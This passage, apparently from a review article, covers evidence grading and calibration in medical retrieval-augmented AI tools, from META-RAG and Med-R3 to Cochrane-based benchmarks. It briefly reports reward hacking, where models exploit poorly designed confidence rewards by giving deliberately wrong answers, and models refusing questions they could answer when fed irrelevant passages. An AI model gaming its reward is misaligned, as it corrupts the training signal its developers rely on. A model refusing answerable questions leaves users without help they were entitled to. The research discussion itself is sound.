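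The best evidence gets an A and the weakest, such as case reports and laboratory findings, gets a D. A U means the system could not assign a grade. An A requires only the best study design achievable for the question, so it is not equivalent to "high certainty" in GRADE. A well-run cohort study, which follows groups of people without assigning their treatment, can earn an A, whereas GRADE would normally start it at low certainty. A current guideline with a strong recommendation can also earn an A, even though panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence.

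UpToDate Expert AI has a narrower collection. It answers only from UpToDate, a medical reference work that has about 7,600 expert contributors and uses GRADE for its recommendations. *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model*, a white paper from UpToDate's owner, Wolters Kluwer, describes how the system breaks a question into its core elements, works out which content it needs, judges the relevance of that content and writes a response. Users see the assumptions behind an answer, such as that the patient isn't pregnant, along with the reasoning steps and links to the UpToDate topics, according to the company's *UpToDate Expert AI*. In the white paper, the company promises "graded" recommendations but doesn't specify whether each AI answer displays the grade.

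Trip Database, a search engine for medical evidence, scores the evidence behind its automated answers by type of source. Its *Understanding the strength of evidence in our clinical Q&A system* (2025) puts guidelines from bodies such as Britain's NICE in the top category, "essential", and systematic reviews and key studies in the next, "desirable". This method is simple and easy to check, but it would not have revealed the weak evidence behind the stroke guidelines' advice on compression stockings.

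### Three uses of a grade

A system can use evidence grades to filter out weak sources, to rank strong sources higher, or to label the passages it gives the model. The choice matters most when the strongest study is not the most relevant one.

Suppose someone asks whether taking zinc every day for years is harmful. The collection holds a cohort study that followed daily users for ten years, and a randomised trial that gave people zinc for a week to treat a cold. A reranker gives the cohort study a relevance score of 2.0 and the trial 1.2. These studies and numbers are invented, but Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence-Based Medicine to Knowledge Graph*, use a formula that shows how a weight would work:

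$$r = a\,s + u_{\text{grade}}$$

Here *s* is the relevance score, *a* sets its scale, and *u* is a penalty (zero or negative) that grows in size as the grade gets weaker. For simplicity, suppose that *a* is 1, the trial's penalty is zero, and only the top passage reaches the model.

| Use of the grade | Cohort study | Trial | Passage the model receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter that admits only trials and reviews | Removed | 1.2 | Trial |
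| Weight, with a penalty of 0.5 for cohort studies | 1.5 | 1.2 | Cohort study |
| Weight, with a penalty of 1.0 for cohort studies | 1.0 | 1.2 | Trial |
| Label only | 2.0 | 1.2 | Cohort study, marked "observational" |

With the filter, the model might answer that a randomised trial found no serious harm. That would be true and backed by a strong source, but a one-week trial can't show the effects of taking zinc for ten years. The filter would also remove the colonoscopy study, despite its strong evidence on bowel perforations.

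Weighting sources by grade avoids an absolute ban, but the result depends on the size of the penalty. In practice, systems usually pass several passages to the model, so a weight may change only their order. Labeling keeps the relevant study and warns the model about its design. It is probably the best of the three options here, provided the warning affects the model's answer.

All three uses work badly if the grade describes only the type of study. Reviewers using GRADE would lower the trial's rating for this question because its evidence on long-term harm is so indirect. A system that gives each document one permanent grade can't make that adjustment.

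### Learning the weight

Zhang and colleagues built their system for sports rehabilitation and graded every document from A to E based on its abstract. Guidelines and expert consensus get an A, systematic reviews a B, randomised trials a C, cohort studies a D and everything else an E. Ranking expert consensus above trials is debatable, since GRADE separates a panel's advice from the certainty of the evidence.

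They fitted the penalties to pairs of passages, one that supports the reference answer and one that doesn't, so that the supporting passage tends to rank higher. The order of the grades is fixed, so an E can never outrank a D on grade alone, but the gaps between penalties can shrink to zero if the grade doesn't help identify the supporting passage.

On 327 test questions, the learned weight brought more high-grade supporting passages into the top 12, raising the researchers' measure of this from 0.36 to 0.47. The weight is designed to do this, so its effect on the whole system is more informative. With the same model and collection, removing the weight lowered the share of supporting passages in the top ten only from 0.812 to 0.810, and the share of key facts that the answers covered from 0.830 to 0.822. Answers also matched the right patients, treatments and outcomes slightly less often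 (0.768, down from 0.788). Zhang and colleagues describe the weight as "calibrating" scores, but these scores rank passages and don't measure the model's confidence in its answer.

### META-RAG: ranking by strength, agreement and fit

*META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) borrows more from systematic reviews. It retrieves 15 articles from a collection of more than four million on PubMed, the main index of medical research, and then applies three steps.

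The first step estimates each article's reliability. An article gets 1 to 7 points for its publication type and up to one more for being recent. A language model also answers three questions about the article's methods, on topics such as randomisation, missing data and blinding.

The second step looks for heterogeneity, or disagreement between articles. The test questions are multiple choice, so the system turns each option into a claim and asks a language model whether each article supports it, opposes it or is irrelevant. It then estimates the variation between the articles, *τ*², with a standard formula from meta-analysis, and calculates how much of that variation disappears when it leaves out article *i*:

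$$\Delta_i = \frac{\tau^2 - \tau^2_{(-i)}}{\tau^2}$$

If four articles support a claim and one opposes it, leaving out the opposing article removes all the disagreement, so its Δ is 1. Leaving out a supporting article makes the split more even, so its Δ is below zero. An article with a high Δ fails the check unless its reliability score is above a set minimum, and an article that fails on every answer option is excluded.

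Reviewers using GRADE would keep the conflicting study and might lower the rating. META-RAG may instead remove the study, so the model receives evidence that looks more consistent than the literature is. This could improve the model's answer but make its confidence less justified.

In the third step, extrapolation, a language model scores how well a study fits the person in the question on population, treatment and outcome. The system adds these scores into a weighted total *T*. The final score is *r*²*T*, where *r* is reliability. Squaring gives reliability a lot of influence. If the zinc trial had a reliability of 6 and the cohort study 4, the cohort study would need a *T* more than 2.25 times as high to rank first.

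Sun and colleagues report a gain of up to 11.4 percentage points in accuracy. It comes from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a set of 300 questions, where META-RAG scored 44.0% and the same model with retrieved articles in random order scored 32.6%. But the model scored 38.7% with no articles at all, so the gain over not retrieving was 5.3 points. A larger test used 5,000 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and five sizes of the model Qwen2.5:

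| Parameters | No articles | Random order | META-RAG | META-RAG minus no articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 24.6% | 23.8% | 25.0% | +0.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.1% | 28.8% | 30.8% | −4.3 |
| 7 billion | 50.6% | 47.2% | 51.0% | +0.5 |
| 14 billion | 58.4% | 56.9% | 60.9% | +2.5 |
| 32 billion | 62.1% | 60.3% | 64.3% | +2.3 |

Articles in random order made all five models worse, while META-RAG raised four of them above their scores without articles. These gains are small and slightly overstated, because Sun and colleagues tried META-RAG with one, two, three and four articles and took the best result, while the model without articles had only one score. They also note that GPT-4o-mini already gets over 90% without articles and may not benefit.

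Removing a single step from the Llama system lowered its accuracy from 44.0% to 40.0% (reliability), 38.7% (heterogeneity) or 34.7% (extrapolation). With 300 questions, four points is only 12 answers, so the first two results are weak evidence. The largest loss came from removing the extrapolation step, which checks whether a study fits the patient and so has more to do with relevance than with the strength of the evidence. None of these tests measured calibration.

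### Med-R3: rewarding a model for strong evidence

A developer can also train a model to look for stronger evidence. *Med-R3* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The first training stage rewards medical reasoning, the second rewards good retrieval, and the third rewards only correct answers in the right format.

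In the second stage, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, gives each retrieved document an evidence level *e* from 1 (strongest) to 6. If the model retrieves *D* documents, the quality part of its reward is

$$R_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}(7 - e_j)$$

A search that returns one level-1 document and one level-4 document scores (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5. Leaving out the level-4 document raises the score to 6, even if it was the only one that answered the question. Two other rewards counteract this incentive, one for correct answers and one for drawing more of the reasoning from retrieved documents.

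Lu and colleagues tested the method on exam questions, rare diseases and realistic health conversations. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B from 28.7% to 56.0%. The best competing method, which also trains a model to search but doesn't reward evidence quality, reached 50.0%. Trained without the quality reward, the model scored 54.2%, so the reward added about 1.8 points of the 27-point gain, a difference that may be due to chance variation between training runs.

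The collection held 600,000 research papers, 10,000 guidelines and 470,000 Wikipedia entries, so Med-R3 tests a preference for strong sources within a mixed set. The main results are again accuracy scores. DeepSeek-V3 judged both the answers and the evidence levels, so any bias it has could affect both.

### What experts found inside the pipeline

All these methods depend on the search finding something worth ranking. Kim and colleagues checked whether it does in what was then the largest expert evaluation of medical retrieval. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. The retrieval collection included PubMed, clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, a medical education resource called StatPearls, and Wikipedia.

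Eighteen people with medical training made 80,502 judgements. Nine of them checked the 16 passages retrieved for each question and the models' choice of which to cite. The other nine, all doctors in specialist training, checked whether the answers were true and complete, measuring completeness against 1,925 "must-have" statements from reference answers. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of these statements.

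Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant (28% for patients' questions and 15% for exam questions). For 31% of questions, none of the 16 retrieved passages was relevant. Together, the passages supported only a third of the must-have statements.

The models then selected poorly from the retrieved passages. GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant ones, and 41% of the retrieved passages it cited were relevant. For Llama, the figures were 28% and 43%. On average, GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant passages and 2.6 irrelevant ones per question.

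Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of individual statements that were true fell by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama, and the share of answers that covered every must-have statement fell by 2.5 points for both. These differences are small, since 2.5 points is five answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other about what was factually correct. But the results don't support the common assumption that retrieval makes a model more factual by default.

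Retrieval's effect on completeness depended on whether the search had worked. The table shows the share of must-have statements that the answers covered without and with retrieval.

| Evidence for the statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

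When the search failed, the models left out things they would otherwise have included. If GPT-4o gains 3.5 points on statements with cited support and loses at least 2.1 on the rest, it must find and cite support for at least about 38% of all statements to break even, and Llama must do so for about half. The passages supported only 33% of the statements, even before the models chose which passages to cite.

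Better sources would prevent some of the errors that Kim and colleagues describe. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned material about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant. Searching only a medical collection would have avoided this. But when someone asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, the models with retrieval gave the length of the flu season instead of the illness, probably because they had retrieved reports on flu in whole populations, which could have come from excellent sources.

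Strong evidence can also lead to a wrong answer. Someone asked GPT-4o for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at once, and it answered 400 mg. The retrieved studies had used 400 mg as a standard dose, often to test whether two products behave alike in the body. Such studies are usually randomised, so a filter for strong designs could easily have let them through.

Kim and colleagues then tried two ways to make the retrieved passages more relevant. They trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages, and they used the model's first attempt at an answer as a new search query. On MedQA questions, the new queries raised the share of passages that the filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%. With both changes and the number of passages that worked best, Llama scored 12 points higher than it did without retrieval on one exam set and 8.2 points higher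 on a harder one. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the same two sets, but nothing on three others where it already scored between 86% and 93%.

Training the filter was important, because GPT-4o found only 32% of the relevant passages when the researchers simply asked it to pick them out. Both models in the evaluation date from 2024, and current models probably write better searches and choose better passages. Even so, the repairs suggest that a developer with a weak search would gain more from fixing it than from adding grades.

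### Changing only the collection

Kim and colleagues compared a broad collection with no collection, and the other three groups changed the ranking or the training. To isolate the effect of restricting the sources, a researcher would change only the collection and keep the model, search method, instructions and number of passages the same. For example, one version could search all of PubMed and the other only guidelines and systematic reviews.

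The test would need a third version that searches a random sample of PubMed the same size as the restricted collection. A smaller collection has fewer distracting passages whatever its quality, so without this comparison the researcher could mistake an effect of size for an effect of grading. The sample should have the same mix of topics as the restricted collection, because a question about zinc isn't a fair test of a collection with nothing on zinc.

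The researcher would also need to record the model's confidence in each answer and report the Brier score alongside accuracy, because restricting retrieval could improve one and worsen the other. If the restriction removes the only relevant study, a well-calibrated model should become less confident or abstain, while a badly calibrated one will answer from training as confidently as before.

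## What retrieved evidence does to a model's confidence

A curated tool's confidence comes from a language model, and most language models are overconfident before they retrieve anything. Much of this overconfidence comes from the later stage of training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this stage on multiple-choice exam questions. The later training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by about 0.13. The usual chat format, with separate turns for the user and the assistant, added almost 0.03 more.

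They then showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 18 points on average when they gave a percentage and by 27 when they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 11 and 22 points. If the models had mainly been flattering the user, they would have been more confident in the answers in the user's turn.

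Only one of the four options in each question was right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence, which reduces the overconfidence without retraining. They didn't test retrieval, but a tool that asks its model how confident it is in an answer it has just written from a Cochrane review probably gets an inflated number too.

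### Right, wrong and conflicting documents

Han and colleagues measured what documents add to this, using a test called HealthContradict. It has 920 yes/no health questions, each with one document that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. They ran six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, one of them adapted to medicine, under five conditions. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", and the researchers took the probability of the chosen word as the model's confidence. These are the averages across the six models:

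| Documents in the input | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.824 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.665 |
| Right one only | 0.916 | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.813 |
| Wrong one only | 0.425 | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.477 |
| Both, right one first | 0.825 | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.754 |
| Both, wrong one first | 0.714 | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.654 |

A correct document improved every measure, while an incorrect one halved accuracy and made the calibration error eight times as large as with the correct document. The AUROC also fell slightly below 0.5, so confidence no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, and double-checking only the low-confidence answers would have worked no better than checking answers at random.

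Some of these errors may come from following instructions. Whenever the models were given a document, they were told to answer from it, so a model could put 99% on "no" because the document implied "no". That confidence might be well founded as a judgment of what the document implied. But curated tools give their models similar instructions, and a user who sees "99%" will assume it applies to the health question.

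When both documents were present, reversing their order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate with the correct document first. The gap was 19 points for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 2 points, which could be chance, for Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the six. Newer models may be less sensitive to order, but one small model is weak evidence for that.

Confidence fell only slightly when the documents conflicted. Adding the wrong document after the right one lowered average confidence by about 5 points and accuracy by 9. Adding it before the right one lowered confidence by 6 points and accuracy by 20.

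One of the questions was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. Given two pages, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" when the supporting page came first and "no" when it came second, both times with a confidence that rounds to 100%. The pages don't directly contradict each other. According to the supporting page, the right workouts raise HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides, a different kind of blood fat. According to the other, exercise strengthens the heart but doesn't directly lower cholesterol. Under GRADE these are separate outcomes, so most of the conflict would disappear.

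### What the results imply for curation

The documents in HealthContradict are ordinary web pages from two large web crawls, and many are written in chatty prose. Most of the wrong ones are pages that a curated collection would leave out. Wrong pages do far more harm than right pages do good, so the results support curation in this one respect.

The averages give a rough estimate of the share of wrong documents a collection can contain before retrieval makes answers worse. Suppose a tool retrieves one document per question and a share *w* of those documents is wrong. Its expected accuracy is 0.916(1 − *w*) + 0.425*w*, which falls below the 0.824 that the models reached without documents once *w* exceeds about 19%. The same calculation for the Brier score gives a break-even point of about 22%. Cutting the share of wrong documents from 20% to 5% would improve the Brier score from about 0.15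 to 0.09. These estimates assume that wrong documents are no more common on hard questions than on easy ones, which is probably too optimistic for the web.

However, Han and colleagues did not compare a curated collection with the open web or give the models evidence grades. The right and wrong pages came from the same crawls, so the experiment shows the value of retrieving a right document, whatever its source. A curated collection can also contain wrong or conflicting documents. For example, the stroke guidelines that recommended compression stockings and the trial that found they didn't work would look equally authoritative to a model.

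The order effect gives one reason to rank strong evidence first. If small models lean towards whatever they read first, putting the best-supported document at the top makes this bias useful, provided that the document is right. This ordering would not make the model's confidence reflect the disagreement further down the list.

### Trial reports taken at face value

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how models respond to false evidence that looks like good evidence. They took 203 questions from MedEvidence, a set built from Cochrane reviews and the randomised trials behind them. Each question supplies trial reports and asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with a treatment than with a comparison. The researchers made four versions of each question, replacing the treatment's name throughout the question and reports with a made-up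 word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. After they dropped three failed cases, 809 altered questions remained, which make up the MedCounterFact set.

The nine models tested included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The models could also answer "uncertain", and without the trial reports they sometimes did, especially when the treatment made no sense. With the reports in the input, they almost never answered "uncertain". They mostly gave the answer that the original trials supported, even when the treatment had been replaced with heroin or a bowling ball.

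The models' written reasoning shows how this happened. One model treated a SIM card as some kind of flat, possibly absorbable material. Another simply planned how to calculate the difference between the "ladder" group and the control group. The reasoning rarely included an objection, though one model's did when cocaine appeared in an HIV regimen.

Mo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell medical treatments from everyday objects using the internal activity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B. After about six mentions of "toaster" in the altered reports, the classifier labeled the word as a treatment. Mentions scattered through random sentences from other trials did not have this effect, so the change came from the false evidence rather than from medical language in general.

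The models' answers are defensible because the questions ask what "these studies" show, and the altered studies do show that the bowling ball worked. For the made-up words, accepting the evidence is arguably correct, because a new drug's name also looks like nonsense to anyone who hasn't seen it. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the evidence they are given, but they object that the models treated toxic substances much like unfamiliar drugs and answered confidently without a warning.

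Attempts to make the models more sceptical did little. Even when the models were told to be sceptical, replacing the real treatment with a false one raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points for every model. The researchers also tested two smaller models with warnings next to the reports, written by another model that flagged implausible or dangerous evidence. The two models became slightly more uncertain but still tended to follow the evidence.

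Those warnings are the closest thing in these experiments to a grade placed beside a study, and their small effect suggests that labels may do little to restrain a model's confidence. The experiments don't test this directly, because MedCounterFact leaves out questions on which the Cochrane reviewers found the evidence insufficient. Larger models, or models trained to use GRADE ratings, might also respond more to labels. But whoever maintains a tool's collection still has to remove fabricated or retracted trials, because the model can't be relied on to detect them.

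### Passages that don't help

A search more often returns passages that are merely useless. An early medical study found that models differ widely in how they handle these. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, gave nine models multiple-choice medical questions with either a passage that explained the answer, three irrelevant passages, or a mixture. They report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Combining the two gives these figures for the largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, on one set of exam questions:

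| Passages in the input | Average confidence | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63% | 60% |
| One that explains the answer | 84% | 93% |
| Three irrelevant ones | 64% | 45% |

When given a passage containing the answer, the model was too cautious. When given irrelevant passages, it got many more questions wrong but stayed just as confident. Other models behaved differently. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fell from 59% correct to 21% even with the helpful passage, which suggests a problem with the prompt's format more than with the evidence. All of these models are now old, so the table is more useful for showing how confidence can differ from accuracy than as a guide to current systems.

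A model could instead decline to answer when the passages are useless. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simple factual questions in English and Chinese. They asked each question 16 times and used the share of answers that agreed as the model's confidence. For a Llama model on the English questions, the Brier score was 0.127 with no passages and 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones. Replacing one of the ten with a helpful passage lowered the score to 0.026, and it hardly changed with 20 passages, only one of them helpful. These scores exclude questions the model refused to answer.

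Irrelevant passages made Qwen2.5-7B refuse more often and answer less accurately. With no passages, it refused 3% of questions, none of which it could have answered. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 36% of all questions, including 36% of those it could have answered from training. Among the questions it did answer, the share it got right fell from 41% to 17%. When one of the ten passages was helpful, it refused no questions and got 86% right.

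Zhou and colleagues picked irrelevant passages that resembled the question in wording and meaning. A narrow collection is likely to return such passages when it doesn't cover a topic, for example ten reviews of other supplements when someone asks about a new one. The model may then refuse a question it could have answered, or give a worse answer than it would have without them.

Their remedy is to measure uncertainty twice, without the passages and with them. The first measurement indicates whether the model already knows the answer, and the change between the two indicates whether the passages helped. Refusal is an option only if neither the model's training nor the passages seem to supply an answer. With ten irrelevant passages, wrongful refusals by the original model fell from 77% with a single cut-off on uncertainty to 28% with this method. A curated tool that used this method would sometimes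 answer from training, and would have to tell the user when it did.

In *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues gave two models a passage containing the answer, then added two more passages of various kinds. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident. Contradictory passages damaged calibration the most because the models made more errors but stayed about as confident as before. In a separate test using ordinary Wikipedia searches, the average expected calibration error (ECE) exceeded 0.4 for each of four models.

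### Abstaining when the documents look wrong

If confidence doesn't fall when the evidence is bad, a system needs another signal to decide when to abstain. Han and colleagues train a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to predict whether an answer is confidently wrong, which they define as a wrong answer with confidence above 70%. It uses the language model's confidence and two related measures, together with embeddings of the question and the documents. Its output is a risk *r* between 0 and 1, which they combine with the confidence *c*:

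$$s = (1-\alpha)\,c - \alpha\,r$$

The weight *α* is 0.5 in their main tests. The system ranks its answers by *s*, gives the highest-ranking ones and abstains on the rest. An answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a risk of 0.80 scores 0.075, while one with a confidence of 0.75 and a risk of 0.20 scores 0.275. The system would therefore rank the second answer higher, despite its lower confidence.

The table shows how many points of accuracy the score gained over ranking by confidence, averaged over the six models.

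| Share of questions answered | Wrong document only | Both, wrong one first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| 50% | +20.4 | +10.4 |
| 25% | +33.4 | +14.4 |

These gains are large, but the baseline was very weak. When the models had only the wrong document, abstaining on their least confident answers left them slightly less accurate than answering everything. For Llama-3.1-8B, the new score raised accuracy on roughly the most trustworthy quarter of answers from 30% to 64%. The same model got 76% right on all the questions with no document, so discarding the document would have worked better than either method if the system had known the document was wrong.

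The method's main weakness is that it requires knowing which condition applies, and in practice that information isn't available. Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each condition, using questions whose right answers they knew, so the detector for wrong documents was trained only on wrong documents. They also trained a detector on drops in confidence instead of known errors. With only the wrong document present, its AUROC was 0.46, compared with 0.72 for the original detector. A real tool would need one detector that works on whatever mixture of documents the search returns, and they did not test one.

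Evidence grades could help a detector. Its inputs could include the certainty of the evidence, the reasons for lowering that certainty, and any disagreement between the retrieved reviews. The language model would not need to change, but someone would first have to collect enough answers with known errors to train the detector.

### Training on noisy passages

Developers can also correct a model's confidence after the fact, for example by learning from past answers that those reported at 90% confidence are right only about 70% of the time. Retrieval makes this harder because the relation between confidence and accuracy changes as the model retrieves documents. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) tested such a correction, fitted before any retrieval, on systems that could search several times. The correction improved calibration after one or two retrievals.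 After the third, the corrected confidence was less well calibrated than the uncorrected confidence for all three models.

Liu and colleagues train the model itself to take account of what it has retrieved. Their method, NOVA, has three rules. If the passages contradict each other, the model should rely on what it learnt in training. It should ignore irrelevant passages, so that they change neither its answer nor its confidence. If no passage helps, it should answer from training, with the confidence it would have had without any passages.

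To build the training data, the researchers start with trivia questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from two sources. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes misleading and irrelevant passages for each question. The model in training then writes several responses, each of which judges whether each passage can answer the question and whether the passages agree as a group, then gives an answer and a confidence. The researchers discard responses that misjudge the passages or don't apply the rules. For each question, they keep the remaining response whose confidence has the lowest Brier score, and they balance the kinds of passages across the data. The model trains on the roughly 2,000 examples that remain.

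Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions, NOVA lowered the average ECE from 0.41 to 0.30. Giving the models the same rules as instructions, without the training, lowered it to 0.35. Training them on the selected answers and confidence figures, but not the judgements about passages, left it at 0.41. So the models seem to have gained from learning to assess their evidence. With ordinary Wikipedia searches in place of the artificial passages, the average ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30. An error of 0.30 is still far too large to take the confidence figures literally.

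The first rule suits a tool that has no way to rank its sources by reliability, which is how Liu and colleagues justify it. With graded sources, the rule would discard useful information. If a high-certainty review contradicts a low-certainty one, a model should usually follow the high-certainty one, and the answer it learned in training may well be older and worse than either review's. A version of NOVA for curated tools could replace the rule with one that weighs the certainty of the evidence. Liu and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to specialised fields such as medicine.

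### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning offers a more general repair. Most developers who train models to reason give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

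Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is the Brier score's usual penalty for stating the wrong number, so the model's expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. That reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. Accuracy and calibration therefore don't conflict under this reward.

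The table compares three ways of stating confidence on an easy question, where the model's best answer has a 90% chance of being right, and a hard one, where the chance is 20%.

| Stated confidence | Easy question | Hard question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The true probability | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Always 95% (bluffing) | 0.81 | −0.52 |
| Always 50% (hedging) | 0.65 | −0.05 |

Bluffing barely lowers the score on the easy question but lowers it a lot on the hard one. Always hedging at 50% lowers the score on both, because 50% is too low for the easy question and too high for the hard one. An ordinary reward for right answers would average 0.9 on the easy question and 0.2 on the hard one in every row, so it gives the model no reason to prefer any row. The model also gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, since that scores exactly zero.

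This last property depends on the choice of score. The logarithmic score also gives its best average result when confidence equals the true probability, but its penalties have no upper limit. If a developer subtracted it instead, a model that had an even chance of being right and honestly reported 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would still earn zero. The model could then learn to give wrong answers with 0% confidence whenever it was less than about 65% sure of its best answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works for scores with bounded penalties. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) confirms that models exploit badly designed rewards in practice, losing accuracy mainly on harder questions.

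Damani and colleagues tested their reward on a version of HotpotQA that imitates imperfect retrieval. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the two relevant ones. Qwen2.5-7B reached an accuracy of 63.0% with an ECE of 0.37 when rewarded only for right answers, and 62.1% with an ECE of 0.03 when trained with the new reward. On six other sets of questions that it had not trained on, the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.21. This was much better than the other model's 0.46 but seven times its own ECE on HotpotQA, so a developer of a medical tool would need to check calibration on medical questions.

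In this scheme the model always answers. A system that may also reply "I don't know" needs a reward for abstaining. If that reward is fixed too low, the model answers when it doesn't know, and if it is fixed too high, the model refuses questions it could answer. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the abstention reward depend on the question. During training, the model answers each question several times from the same documents. Each answer earns 1 if right or −1 if wrong, minus half the squared gap between confidence and outcome. A wrong answer therefore earns about −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30%.

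The reward for abstaining comes from how the model's other attempts at the question turned out. The method starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, updates on the attempts, and calculates the probability *h* that the model's true success rate on the question is below one half. Abstaining then earns

$$R_{\text{abstain}} = 0.5\,(2h - 1)$$

If six attempts give an answer and only one is right, *h* is about 0.94 and the model scores 0.44 for abstaining, far more than for a wrong answer. If five of the six are right, *h* is about 0.06 and abstaining scores −0.44, far less than a right answer. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and to answer the rest. Zhang and colleagues report that their method reduced the average ECE by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

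Two 2026 papers extend these rewards. *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* requires systems that search before answering to state their confidence from 0 to 100.

All these rewards need an answer key, and for graded evidence the key determines what the model's confidence refers to. Suppose a developer uses the conclusions of Cochrane reviews as the key, and the correct answer to whether zinc shortens colds is therefore "yes". A model given the review can match the key almost every time, so it gets the highest reward by stating nearly 100% confidence, even though the certainty of the evidence is low. It would be well calibrated about what Cochrane concluded but probably overconfident about zinc. The developer could avoid this by asking explicitly what the review found, and by training confidence in the claim itself only on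 questions that later and better trials have settled.

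## Whether models can judge and state the strength of evidence

A curated tool that retrieves Cochrane's zinc review can copy its low GRADE rating, but a search usually returns individual papers, which carry no grade because GRADE rates all the evidence on an outcome together. If a tool finds five trials of a new supplement, the model has to judge whether they are biased, agree with each other and fit the question, then state in its answer how strong the evidence is.

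### Drawing conclusions from the reviewers' own studies

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind Cochrane reviews and checked whether the models reached the reviewers' conclusions. Because the models receive the right studies, a bad search can't explain their mistakes. The test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews, and Mo and colleagues altered questions from it for their own study. For each question, the model picks one of five answers about a treatment's effect on an outcome: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. "Insufficient data" means no study had enough data to analyse, while "uncertain effect" means the reviewers did the analysis but couldn't draw a firm conclusion.

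The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% right (95% interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer. Accuracy also rose with the certainty of the evidence, so the models were least reliable where users most need a warning. This finding probably overlaps with the poor results on "uncertain effect", since "uncertain" is GRADE's standard wording for very low certainty.

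Models also did much better when each study on its own supported the right answer. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% when all the studies did and 41% when none did. A reviewer sometimes has to reach a conclusion that no single study supports, for example when several small trials each look inconclusive but show a benefit once pooled. However, the gap in scores is partly a result of how agreement was measured. Polzak and colleagues determined what each study supported by asking DeepSeek V3 the same question with only that study in its input. For a question with a single study, "full agreement" therefore means little more than that DeepSeek V3 had already answered it correctly.

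In a second version of the test, the prompt told models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering, but they still put too much weight on weak findings. Mo and colleagues found something similar with their sceptical prompts. Models trained to reason at length did not do consistently better, and extra training on medical text lowered accuracy in most cases.

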